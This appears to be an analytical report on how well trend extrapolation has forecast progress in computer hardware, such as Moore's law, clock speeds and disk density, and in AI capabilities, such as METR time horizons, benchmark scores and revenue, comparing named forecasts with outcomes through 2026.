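Money and electricity limit how fast compute can grow. If compute grows fourfold a year and chips do 40% more work per unit of energy each year, electricity use has to grow nearly threefold a year, or almost 70-fold in four years. Power plants and grid connections can take years to build. Spending can grow faster than revenue only while investors cover the difference. Either limit could lengthen doubling times without stopping growth. If compute grew twofold a year instead of fourfold, it would double every year instead of every six months.

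AI could make up for such a slowdown by speeding up algorithmic progress, but the speedup would have to be large. Ho and colleagues estimate that capabilities improve by 0.55 units a year, with algorithms contributing 0.30. If training compute stopped growing altogether, algorithms would have to contribute the full 0.55 to keep up that pace. AI would have to make algorithmic progress 1.8 times as fast while the compute for experiments probably stopped growing too.

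## Trend forecasts in computing since 1965

For about sixty years, engineers have forecast progress in computer hardware by extending exponential trends, and many of their forecasts have already proved right or wrong. Forecasts of the number of transistors on a chip have mostly been accurate. Clock speeds and disk capacities also grew steadily for decades, but then their growth slowed sharply, which hardware makers did not predict.

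### Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, the head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, forecast how many components a chip would hold ten years later. He argued that putting more components on a piece of silicon makes each one cheaper, but larger circuits are more likely to contain a defect that ruins them, so at any given time some number of components gives the lowest cost per component. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965. It had been doubling about every year, and at that rate it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

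According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his trend line through only five points. But he also supported the forecast with an estimate of chip size. Existing methods could fit about 250,000 components into a square inch, so a chip with 65,000 would need about a quarter of a square inch.

The forecast was nearly right. The most complex chip of 1975 had about 32,000 components, as Moore (1995) recalled in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*. That was one doubling short of the forecast, so the number of components had doubled about every 13 months over the decade instead of every 12.

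Moore, by then at Intel, revised the forecast in 1975. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the growth since 1959 into three factors, which multiply to about 65,000:

| Source of growth, 1959 to 1975 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines | 32 | 5.0 |
| Less wasted space on the chip | 100 | 6.6 |

Moore credited the last factor to engineers' "cleverness" and thought it was nearly used up. The newest memory chips had so little unused space that better designs could improve on them at most fourfold. The other two factors alone give 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one about every 21 months. Moore predicted that growth would slow to one doubling every two years.

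Moore forecast the slope well but got the timing wrong. Intel had a larger memory chip of the same kind almost ready and was working on an even larger one, so he allowed for about five more years of annual doubling. Then engineers found that stray particles from a chip's packaging could erase data, especially in this kind of memory. The larger chips never reached the market, and growth slowed immediately. Over five years, annual doubling would have produced 32-fold growth, while doubling every 21 months produces about 7-fold growth. Moore later wrote that the calculation alone would have given a better forecast, and blamed "too much information" about coming products.

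The pace after 1975 depends on what one counts. In Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law extended*, Moore said that the number of transistors on a chip had doubled every 18 months for a while. Mollick (2006), a historical study of Moore's law, found that the number of transistors per square millimetre of memory chip doubled about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. That measure leaves out growth in chip size.

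### Why clock speeds stopped rising

For decades, smaller transistors were also faster. Moore noted in 1965 that a smaller circuit could run at higher speed "for the same power per unit area". In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the rule, now called Dennard scaling. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor k and lower its voltage by the same factor. The power it uses is proportional to

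C · V² · f

C is the capacitance (the charge the transistor stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed (cycles per second). C and V each fall by a factor of k, while f can rise by a factor of k, so the power falls by a factor of k². The area also falls by a factor of k², so the chip can run k times as fast without producing more heat per square millimetre.

Intel's first Pentium 4 processors, released in November 2000, ran at up to 1.5 gigahertz (GHz), or 1.5 billion cycles per second, and the company expected the design to reach 10 GHz eventually. Four years later the Pentium 4 was at 3.8 GHz. If its speed had kept growing by the same percentage each year, it would have reached 10 GHz in early 2009. But Intel never sold a faster Pentium 4, and twenty years later its fastest desktop processors ran at only about 6 GHz, in short bursts.

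By the early 2000s, engineers could no longer lower the voltage in step with the dimensions, because a transistor leaks some current even when it is off, and the leakage rises steeply as they lower the voltage at which it switches on. If V stays the same while C falls and f rises, each transistor uses as much power as before, but k² as many fit in the same area. Shrinking by a factor of 1.4 then doubles the heat per square millimetre. Chipmakers avoided this by holding clock speeds down.

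Transistor counts kept growing. Nvidia's largest graphics chip had about 3 billion transistors in 2010 and 80 billion in 2022, doubling about every two and a half years. Designers used the extra transistors to put more processors on each chip, which helps with work that can be split into parts that run in parallel. Programs that have to run one step after another gained much less. Someone who had forecast only the number of transistors would have been roughly right, but badly wrong to infer that every program would keep speeding up at the old rate.

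### The 40-terabyte drive for $40

Hard disks improved even faster than chips for a while. Their capacity grew about a thousandfold in the 15 years to 2005, and people named the trend Kryder's law after Mark Kryder, then the chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate. In *After Hard Drives* (2009), Kryder and Kim asked whether any new kind of memory could replace disks by 2020. They assumed that data per square inch would keep growing by about 40% a year. At that rate, a laptop-sized drive with two disks would hold about 40 terabytes in 2020 and cost about $40.

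Two-disk drives of that size held 2 TB in 2020, a twentieth of the forecast. *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), a news report on the study, gave the forecast as 14 TB, which was still seven times too high. The forecast price works out at $1 per terabyte, but the storage company Backblaze was still paying about $14 in November 2022, according to Backblaze's *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte*. Backblaze had paid $114 per terabyte in 2009, so its price fell by about 14% a year and took about four and a half years to halve. With 40% annual growth in density and a constant price per drive, the price per terabyte would have halved every two years.

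Disk prices were already falling more slowly in 2010, according to a graph that David Rosenthal published on DSHR's Blog (2016). Floods in Thailand closed disk factories and raised prices in 2011, but they were not the main cause of the slowdown. By 2014, two and a half years after the floods, storage cost more than seven times what the earlier trend implied.

The underlying problem was that the existing way of recording data on disks was near its limits and its successor, heat-assisted recording, was late. In the new method, a laser warms a tiny spot on the disk so that the drive can write smaller bits. Another post on DSHR's Blog (2016) shows that Seagate's 2008 roadmap had this method replacing the old one in 2009. It was only beginning to reach customers in early 2025, 23 years after Seagate first demonstrated it, according to *Hard Disk Unexpectedly Not Dead* (DSHR's Blog, 2025).

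Forecasters were slow to accept the lower rate. Density grew by only about 15% a year from 2009 to 2014. Late in 2014, AIwire's *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by ’25* (2014) reported that an industry group still projected growth of 30% a year and drives of up to 100 TB by 2025. Disk density has recently grown by about 8% a year, and Seagate's heat-assisted drive in early 2025 held 32 TB. The Register (2014) made a better forecast that autumn. It calculated that density would have to rise 44-fold in six years to meet Kryder and Kim's forecast, and concluded that this would not happen.

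Kryder and Kim also underestimated flash memory, which is used in phones and solid-state drives. According to the 2009 news report, they expected it to reach technical limits before 2020 and stop getting denser. Manufacturers got round those limits by stacking memory cells in layers. In March 2026, Lauhoff and Shahidi reported in *Data Storage Trends* that flash and magnetic tape were still getting denser while progress in disks had slowed.

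Kryder and Kim were still right in their main conclusion, that disks would remain cheaper per terabyte than any alternative in 2020. Flash cost nearly ten times as much as disk in 2009, and Western Digital, a disk maker, still put the ratio at six in 2025. The study's large errors about both technologies did not change which was cheaper, but a budget that assumed $1 per terabyte would have been too small.

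### Early forecasts of the end

People have also predicted the end of Moore's law many times. In the late 1970s chipmakers expected photolithography, the technique they still use to print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, to become useless by the mid-1980s. Mollick describes how some firms developed expensive replacements, while gradual improvements kept photolithography working well past the expected barrier.

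Moore made similar mistakes and was open about them. In the 1995 paper he recalled that "some of us" had doubted that ordinary optics could print lines much finer than one micron, a thousandth of a millimetre. He wrote that he had learned not to predict an insurmountable roadblock, but he still saw no way for conventional optics to go below 0.18 microns. Chipmakers later used ultraviolet light to print features several times smaller. In Silicon UK's *Prediction Accurate, 44 Years Later*, written around 2009, Moore said silicon chips had "maybe five" more good years.

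*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of forecasting methods, describes a later test in which Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to the transistor counts of processors from 1970 to 2014 and used it to forecast the next four years. All the actual counts fell within their prediction intervals. Four years is a short test after 44 years of data, but it covers almost exactly the years after Moore had expected the trend to end, and it shows that the trend continued.

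These forecasters knew the limits of the methods they were using, but could not know how far engineers would improve those methods or what would replace them. Kryder and Kim underestimated flash for this reason. Backblaze made a similar mistake in 2017, when it announced that disk prices could not fall much further. They fell by 56% over the next five years. The disk industry made the opposite mistake when it assumed that a replacement for its existing methods would arrive on time.

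The people who worried about limits were partly right. Dennard scaling ended, transistor counts now double more slowly than in the 1980s, and companies kept up the pace only by spending far more on research. In a 1995 paper, Moore also argued that money would set the limit before physics did. The chip industry had made up 0.1% of world output in 1986, and if the trend continued, it would reach 1% by about 2005, 10% by about 2025, and 100% by the middle of the century. Its growth therefore had to slow, while the cost of factories was still rising exponentially. The same reasoning applies to spending on AI, but it doesn't give a useful date for the slowdown in either case.

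### Moore's law against Wright's law

Back-tests give better evidence of how well trend forecasting works in general than a few famous forecasts do, because people remember the forecasts that were spectacularly right or wrong. In a back-test, researchers apply one forecasting rule to past data on many technologies and score its predictions against what happened next.

In 2013 Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues published a back-test of six formulas on 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy technologies and computer hardware. The two best known are

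Moore's law: cost = a · e^(−mt)

Wright's law: cost = b · x^(−w)

Here t is time, x is the total number of units produced, and a, b, m and w are constants that differ between technologies. In this general version of Moore's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage every year. In Wright's law, they fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, because manufacturers learn from experience. The other four formulas used annual production instead of the total, combined production with time, or varied the same ideas in other ways.

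Wright's law made the best forecasts, but *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes the researchers as saying that "Moore's law is not far behind". The difference is small because Wright's law turns into Moore's law when total production grows exponentially. Suppose costs fall by 20% with each doubling of total production, and total production grows by 40% a year. It then doubles about every two years, and costs fall by about 10% every year, as Moore's law requires.

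The two laws give different forecasts only when growth in production speeds up or slows down. If production stopped, costs would stop falling under Wright's law but keep falling at the old rate under Moore's law. AI forecasters face the same problem when they ask what would happen to time horizons if spending on compute grew more slowly. The back-test offers little help because production of most of these technologies grew fairly steadily.

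For the same reason, agreement between the two laws is weak evidence that a forecast is right. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond et al., 2017) compared the two laws' errors and found that in the vast majority of cases both were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

### How errors grow with time

Nagy and colleagues found which formula was best, but a forecaster also needs to know how large the error is likely to be. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) derived a formula for the likely size of the error and tested it on 53 technologies.

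They treated progress as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average change per year (the drift) and n is a random shock. The usual method, a straight line fitted to the logarithms, treats each deviation as temporary, so that next year's cost should be back near the line. In a random walk every shock is permanent. If a breakthrough makes a product 20% cheaper than expected this year, the forecasts for all later years are 20% lower too.

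Farmer and Lafond always start a forecast from the latest value, which on average gave more accurate forecasts than a fitted line, especially over short periods. The case for starting an AI time-horizon forecast from the latest model rather than the fitted line is weaker, because some of a record-setting model's lead may be measurement error, which will not carry over to the next model.

In a random walk, a forecast can go wrong because new shocks accumulate, and because the forecaster has estimated the drift from limited data. If the forecaster has m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error, in units of K², is

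(m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The τ in the brackets comes from the accumulating shocks and the τ²/m from the error in the drift. The fraction in front corrects for having to estimate K as well, and matters only when m is small. The square root of the whole expression gives the typical error in multiples of K:

| Years ahead | 5 yearly changes | 16 yearly changes | 33 yearly changes |
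|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 |

Forecast error grows roughly as the square root of the time ahead when the record is long. If the record is short, the error grows almost in proportion to the time ahead, because a wrong slope puts the forecast further off each year.

Farmer and Lafond use solar panels as an example. Their data covered 33 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15, and the price in 2013 was $0.82 per watt. The central forecast for 2023 is 0.82 · e^(−1.0), or $0.30. The table gives a typical error of 3.7 times 0.15, or 0.56. Since y is a logarithm, this means a factor of e^0.56, or about 1.75, in either direction. There was therefore about a two in three chance that the 2023 price would be between $0.17 and $0.53.

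Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making every forecast they could from each point in the past, using only the six years of data before it. This gave 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They concluded that the shocks are correlated, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Their correction for this widens the solar range to between $0.15 and $0.62. With the correction, the errors of very different technologies followed nearly the same distribution.

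Forecast errors also shrank as the researchers increased the record length, m, from 4 to 16, the longest they could test on a reasonable number of technologies. If growth rates often changed permanently, shorter records would have given better forecasts because they leave out outdated data. This result is some of the best evidence that trends in technology tend to persist. It also counts against fitting an AI trend to only the last year or two, unless the pace has really changed.

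### Trend models and experts

Instead of extending a trend, forecasters can ask people who know the technology. In 2021, Jing Meng and colleagues compared the two approaches on six energy technologies that had both older expert forecasts and data on actual costs. They used versions of Moore's and Wright's laws to make forecasts from past data, then checked these and the expert forecasts against 2019 costs. The trend models were closer overall, but nearly all the forecasts were too pessimistic. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* reports that every method tended to underestimate progress.

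Six technologies from one industry is a small sample, and government support for clean energy probably helped several of them at once. Farmer and Lafond, by contrast, found that costs fell slightly more slowly than predicted in forecasts more than 11 years ahead, though they had much less data at that range. So neither study supports a general rule that trend forecasts are too optimistic or too cautious.

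Experts can also be wrong for a long time without correcting themselves. Farmer and Lafond say that forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. They suggest possible causes such as vested interests and experts copying each other, but still recommend using expert judgment alongside trend models. With disk drives, for example, an engineer who knew that heat-assisted recording was years behind schedule had good reason to doubt the 40% growth rate, and a formula fitted to past prices could not have included that information.

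### The technologies that are missing

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because the data did not show that they were improving. The 13 included crude oil, petrol, corn and nuclear power, whose costs had risen. Dropping them was reasonable in a study of improving technologies, but the choice relied on each technology's full history. A forecaster in the middle of that history could not have known which technologies to leave out, and someone who extended a few years of falling costs could have been forecasting one of the 13. The published errors are therefore probably smaller than a forecaster who has just noticed a new trend should expect, though Farmer and Lafond report that removing various data sets made little difference to their basic results.

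The researchers chose data mainly by availability, and 39 of the 53 remaining technologies are chemicals or metals. Only four are computer hardware. Much of the data on chemicals comes from a book published in 1972, so those records stop just before the oil crisis of 1973 made many of the chemicals more expensive to produce.

Hard disks are one of the four, and show how badly the formula can fail when a trend breaks. In Farmer and Lafond's 20 years of disk data, the logarithm of the cost fell by 0.58 a year, with a K of 0.32. A forecast made from these figures in 2009 for the price Backblaze would pay in November 2022 would have been too low by a factor of nearly 400. Even with the correction for correlated shocks, the formula puts 95% of outcomes within a factor of less than 100 of the forecast. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break, but argue that such breaks are not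 large or common enough to make forecasting useless. That may hold across their 53 technologies, but someone who depends on just one of them could still be badly misled by its forecast.

Choosing which measurements to plot can also make a single trend look smoother. Moore's 1975 chart has no chips from 1965 to 1968 because, according to Mollick, Moore wanted to plot only chips close to the most complex that anyone could make, and found none in those years. In 1977 Robert Noyce, Moore's Intel co-founder, used the same chart in two widely read articles without explaining the gap, and readers saw twenty years of unbroken growth. Including the missing chips would have made the line much less regular. METR's trend line likewise covers only record-setting models, so it looks smoother than progress in general.

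The definition of Moore's law changed as well. Mollick argues that it is several laws that replaced one another. It first described the most economical number of components per chip, then the density of memory chips, and later the speed of processors. People settled on a doubling time for the later period only after they had seen the data. The law's reputation for accuracy therefore comes partly from these revisions and partly from the very large growth in transistor counts. Chipmakers also planned their products around the law, which helped make it true.

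### What hardware can say about AI

Time horizons have a short history, but Farmer and Lafond made each forecast in their test from only six years of data. Their formula can therefore give a rough idea of how wrong an AI forecast might be if time horizons behave like the cost of other technologies.

The formula needs a value for K. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also more erratic, with K equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. METR's doubling time of 207 days equals a yearly rise of 1.22 in the natural logarithm, which gives a K of about 0.95. That estimate extrapolates beyond their data, in which the fastest technology, DNA sequencing, improved by 0.84 a year.

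With six yearly changes, from 2019 to 2025, the typical error of a forecast four years ahead is about 4.6 doublings. At 207 days per doubling, this moves the forecast date by about two and a half years in either direction. This range is much wider than Kwa and colleagues' 80% interval for a one-month horizon, which covered about two years in total and left out most of their uncertainty.

The same calculation makes recent surprises look less remarkable. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, a doubling time of 207 days gives a horizon of about 13 hours in November 2026. METR measured up to 27 hours on its newer tasks, about one doubling above that. The formula's typical error over those 19 months is about two and a half doublings, so the old trend has not clearly failed. However, Epoch AI's tests on several measures give separate evidence that progress sped up.

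The comparison is limited because METR's doubling times depend partly on its choice of tasks, while anyone who counts the transistors on a chip should get the same answer. Farmer and Lafond had a milder version of this problem with products such as televisions, which got better as well as cheaper, and they expected cleaner units of measurement to improve their forecasts. Their data also mostly cover the cost of making a known product. A time horizon measures whether an AI can do something new, which has no close equivalent in the back-tests.

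Hardware trends also give a reason to doubt that related measures will keep growing together. Transistor counts and clock speeds rose together for decades because one physical relationship connected them, and their growth diverged within a few years when that relationship broke down. METR's 50% and 80% horizons have so far grown at almost the same rate, but researchers understand much less about what connects them than engineers did about transistors. A long run of accurate forecasts for the 50% horizon would not show that the 99% horizon will grow as fast.

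## How forecasts of AI progress have scored

Forecasts of AI progress have a much shorter record than forecasts of computer hardware. Most of the scored forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred, but several well-known forecasts for 2025 predicted faster progress. Many forecasters also adjusted the measured trend using their own judgment, so it helps to check what extrapolating the trend alone would have predicted.

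### The 2021 contest

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, asked professional forecasters to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. MATH consists of problems from maths competitions, and MMLU of multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level. The other two test image and video recognition. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool, and the forecasters gave probability distributions as well as central estimates. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first year's forecasts with the results:

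| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the AI) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The results for MATH and MMLU were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was slower than forecast on only one of the four benchmarks, adversarial CIFAR-10, which measures robustness rather than capability.

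In August 2021, forecasters had hardly any trend to extend on MATH, because researchers had tried only a few models. The best score was 6.9%. The forecasters expected just over 50% by June 2025, so the odds of a correct answer would roughly double every year. Steinhardt found that surprisingly fast at the time, but AI reached the level forecast for 2025 within the first year. Google published the 50.3% result on the day of the first-year deadline, so the forecasters would have looked much better if the deadline had been one day earlier.

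The forecasters' platform limited how wide some of their distributions could be, but this does not explain the miss. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast without this limit from Samotsvety, a group with a strong track record. The score reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026. A commenter on Steinhardt's post suggested looking at how scores on other new benchmarks had changed. On one of them, Lambada, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

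Steinhardt then registered personal forecasts for June 2023, which did much better when *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) scored them. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle.

### Forecasts that were too fast in 2025

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described month by month how AI might come to automate AI research. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score rose to 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

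Many others made the same mistake. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed a survey of 421 people, recruited mainly through posts on X and a monthly AI newsletter. Their median forecast for SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was 88%, but the result was 80.9%. Some had argued that benchmarks usually saturate quickly once scores start to climb. But the models Epoch AI tested had, between them, only ever fixed 87% of the benchmark's bugs.

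The scenario's forecast of time horizons is harder to score because the graph published with it contained an error. The AI Futures Project found that, by the end of 2025, 80% time horizons had grown at 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected central path from the same forecasting model.

The corrected path reaches an 80% horizon of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026. METR's November figure of 27 hours is for 50% success. Horizons at 80% success have been four to six times shorter, which suggests about 4.5 to 7 hours and would make the corrected path too high by a factor of about 20. The path could still match the data for 2025 because it grows faster than exponentially.

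The AI Futures Project estimated that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in its AI 2027 scenario, based on all the scenario's quantitative predictions for that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who did the grading, raised this to about 75% in July 2026. AI 2027 was likely to turn out too fast, because it used the year its writers considered most likely, and their median dates were later.

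Greenblatt had also thought the 50% horizon might reach 8 hours by August 2025, because companies were spending much more on reinforcement learning and training much larger models. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress in 2025 was still about 50% faster than the historical rate, though Greenblatt thought a single jump with o3 might explain the difference.

In response, Greenblatt gave a 15% chance, down from 25%, that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, and made a new forecast that the doubling time would be about 170 days for the next two years. Greenblatt thought a doubling time averaging 96 days up to the start of 2028 was unlikely, but METR's estimate in November 2026 was about 110 days.

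### Forecasts that were too slow in 2026

The results had changed by October 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people on 38 questions and found that superforecasters and experts did equally well overall. The tournament covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI.

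Todd says company leaders were a little too optimistic, and that events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. One of their boldest forecasts is still unresolved. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's statement of March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic used the term for systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines.

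Todd's own forecasts were more bullish than most. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems, Todd predicted 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year earlier.

Todd gives two reasons for these misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but growth stayed on the new one. Todd had also treated each percentage point as the same amount of progress. The progress that doubles a score from 2% to 4% may later double it from 10% to 20%, not just raise it to 12%.

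Correcting both mistakes would not have been enough to forecast FrontierMath scores accurately. According to Epoch AI's survey, the best score rose from 24% after o3's results to 40.7% at the end of 2025, so the odds of a correct answer slightly more than doubled in about a year. The same growth in the odds over another year would have taken the score to about 60%.

The largest miss was on a question that had no trend line. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers forecast when AI would solve a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027, partly because solving problems with known answers seemed a long way from having new ideas.

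Cotra kept much closer to a trend. The January 2026 forecast started from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of five hours, which would have grown to a little under 20 by the end of the year at the long-run pace. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. In March, Cotra judged this forecast far too low and guessed over 100 hours, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours and AI agents had written a C compiler and moved a large game to a new platform, jobs that would take a person weeks or months.

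So far the January forecast looks better than the March one. METR's November estimate of 27 hours, measured on harder tasks, is close to the January median. The March forecast, which goes from 12 hours to 100 by December, requires a doubling every three and a half months, about the pace METR later measured. If that forecast turns out too high, the likely cause is its starting point. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to about 7 hours without the public tasks, and the same growth from there gives 60 hours instead of 100.

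### What the trend alone would have given

The original 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues gave a doubling time of 207 days over the long run and 143 days for models from 2024. The table applies both doubling times to the best model at about the time of each forecast. Rows marked 80% use 80% horizons, which have grown at nearly the same rate.

| Forecast | At 207 days | At 143 days | Forecast value | Outcome |
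|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's fast case, August 2025 | 1.6 h | 2.1 h | 8 h | 2.3 h |
| Corrected *AI 2027* path, end of 2026 (80%) | 2.7 h | 6.9 h | about 120 h | roughly 4.5 to 7 h in November |
| Most forecasters in Todd's comparison, end of 2026 (80%) | 2.3 h | 5.0 h | 3 h | passed 3 h in April |
| Greenblatt's 170-day pace, November 2026 | 11 h | 22 h | 15 h | up to 27 h |
| Cotra's January median, end of 2026 | 18 h | 34 h | 24 h | up to 27 h in November |

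In every row, the outcome is closer to the 143-day projection than to the 207-day one. The two forecasts that were far too high came from arguments that growth would become much faster than anyone had measured. The other three fell between the two projections because the forecasters gave the long-run trend too much weight. Todd's own forecast for the 80% horizon was 6 hours, slightly above the 143-day projection, and seems to be on track.

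The forecasters who predicted too little progress did trust a trend, but they fitted it to too long a period. This was harder to see at the time. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the recent trend because so few models supported it, and Farmer and Lafond's back-test had found that longer records gave better forecasts. Someone who extrapolated the most recent pace in every field would often mistake noise for a trend.

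METR's changes to its tasks also affect the scoring. The fourth row starts from GPT-5's 137-minute horizon on the original tasks. On the enlarged suite, GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes. From that starting point, Greenblatt's doubling time of 170 days gives about 24 hours for November 2026, which is nearly right.

### How much independent evidence there is

These forecasts all rely on the same few years of data, and their results depended on a handful of models, so they are not five separate tests of trend forecasting. If the growth that began in 2024 had faded, the slow forecasts would have looked sensible and the 143-day projection would have been too high in most rows.

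Forecasters also change their minds together. The podcast host Rob Wiblin says that expected dates for transformative AI moved closer across the field in early 2025, after the first reasoning models, then further away in the second half of the year. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their dates closer again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5.

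The verdict therefore depends on when someone scores the forecasts. In August 2025, SWE-bench Verified scores were below the *AI 2027* prediction and GPT-5 was far below 8 hours, so a reviewer could reasonably have concluded that the enthusiasts expected too much. Todd reviewed many of the same people 14 months later and found the opposite.

Forecasters have been overconfident both when they overestimated progress and when they underestimated it. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On a question about how well AI would do in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no result could have fallen within more than half of them. Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours, which was meant to have a 60% chance of containing the answer, was probably too narrow as well. METR's confidence interval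 for Opus 4.5 implies a 60% range about as wide for the starting point alone, which left almost no room for uncertainty about the pace of progress.

### Benchmarks and effects in the world

Forecasts of benchmark scores and forecasts of AI's effects can be wrong in opposite directions. Epoch AI's survey asked the same people about both:

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
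|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The respondents expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else, yet revenue was nearly twice their forecast. Part of this was a level error, because the survey gave them a revenue figure of $4.7 billion that was several months old, while the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple each year, and even tripling from $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold, so most of the miss was a slope error.

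*AI 2027* also had mixed results. It predicted that the leading company would have annualised revenue of $18 billion at the end of 2025, and OpenAI had about $20 billion. It predicted $38 billion for September 2026, and by Todd's count Anthropic had around $65 billion. But OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario. AI also contributed less to research in 2025 than predicted, mainly because *AI 2027* had overestimated how much AI was helping at the start of the year.

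Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and they were right. Benchmark forecasts had been too low, but raising every other forecast to match would have made the revenue forecast more accurate and the forecasts for jobs and public concern less accurate.

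## Why the remaining cases can take most of the effort

AI's effects on jobs may lag behind its benchmark scores because a score counts the cases an AI gets right, while an employer also has to deal with the ones it gets wrong. According to the Pareto-style argument, fixing those failures takes far more work than you would expect from their number. Whether this is true depends on how common the different kinds of failure are, and whether it delays the effects on jobs depends on how fast the effort grows.

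### Two rules of thumb and a claim about nines

In the mid-1920s the engineer Joseph Juran noticed that a few kinds of defect caused most of the trouble in a factory. He later saw the same pattern in absenteeism and car accidents, and named it after Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian economist who had studied the unequal distribution of wealth. In *The Non-Pareto Principle; Mea Culpa*, Juran (1974) admitted that the name was a mistake, because Pareto had not meant his models to apply outside economics. Juran had made the generalisation himself.

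The Pareto principle's 80/20 split is only a rough rule of thumb. Shape of Code's *Non-trivial data analysis using coding agents* (2026) describes a study of 100 software projects that tested whether 20% of the files contain 80% of the defects, and found the split "somewhat fuzzy in practice". The version about effort, in which the last fifth of cases takes four fifths of the work, also assumes that each cause takes about the same amount of work to fix.

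Programmers have a similar rule. Tom Cargill of Bell Labs joked that the first 90% of the code takes the first 90% of the development time, and the last 10% takes the other 90%. The times add up to 180% because software projects run late. Bentley (1985) included the joke in *Bumper-Sticker Computer Science*, a collection of programmers' sayings, and advised readers to treat them all with some skepticism. Taken literally, Cargill's rule is milder than the Pareto version, since the last tenth of the code takes only half of the total time.

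Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, said in an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*) that "every single nine is the same amount of work". A nine of reliability is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, as from 90% success to 99%, so a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first of the nines it needs. He limited the claim to work where failure has serious consequences, which includes software that handles people's personal data but not casual programming.

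If Karpathy is right, going from 90% to 99.9% takes twice as much work as getting to 90%. Many people who use the Pareto-style argument instead expect each nine to take several times as much work as the one before.

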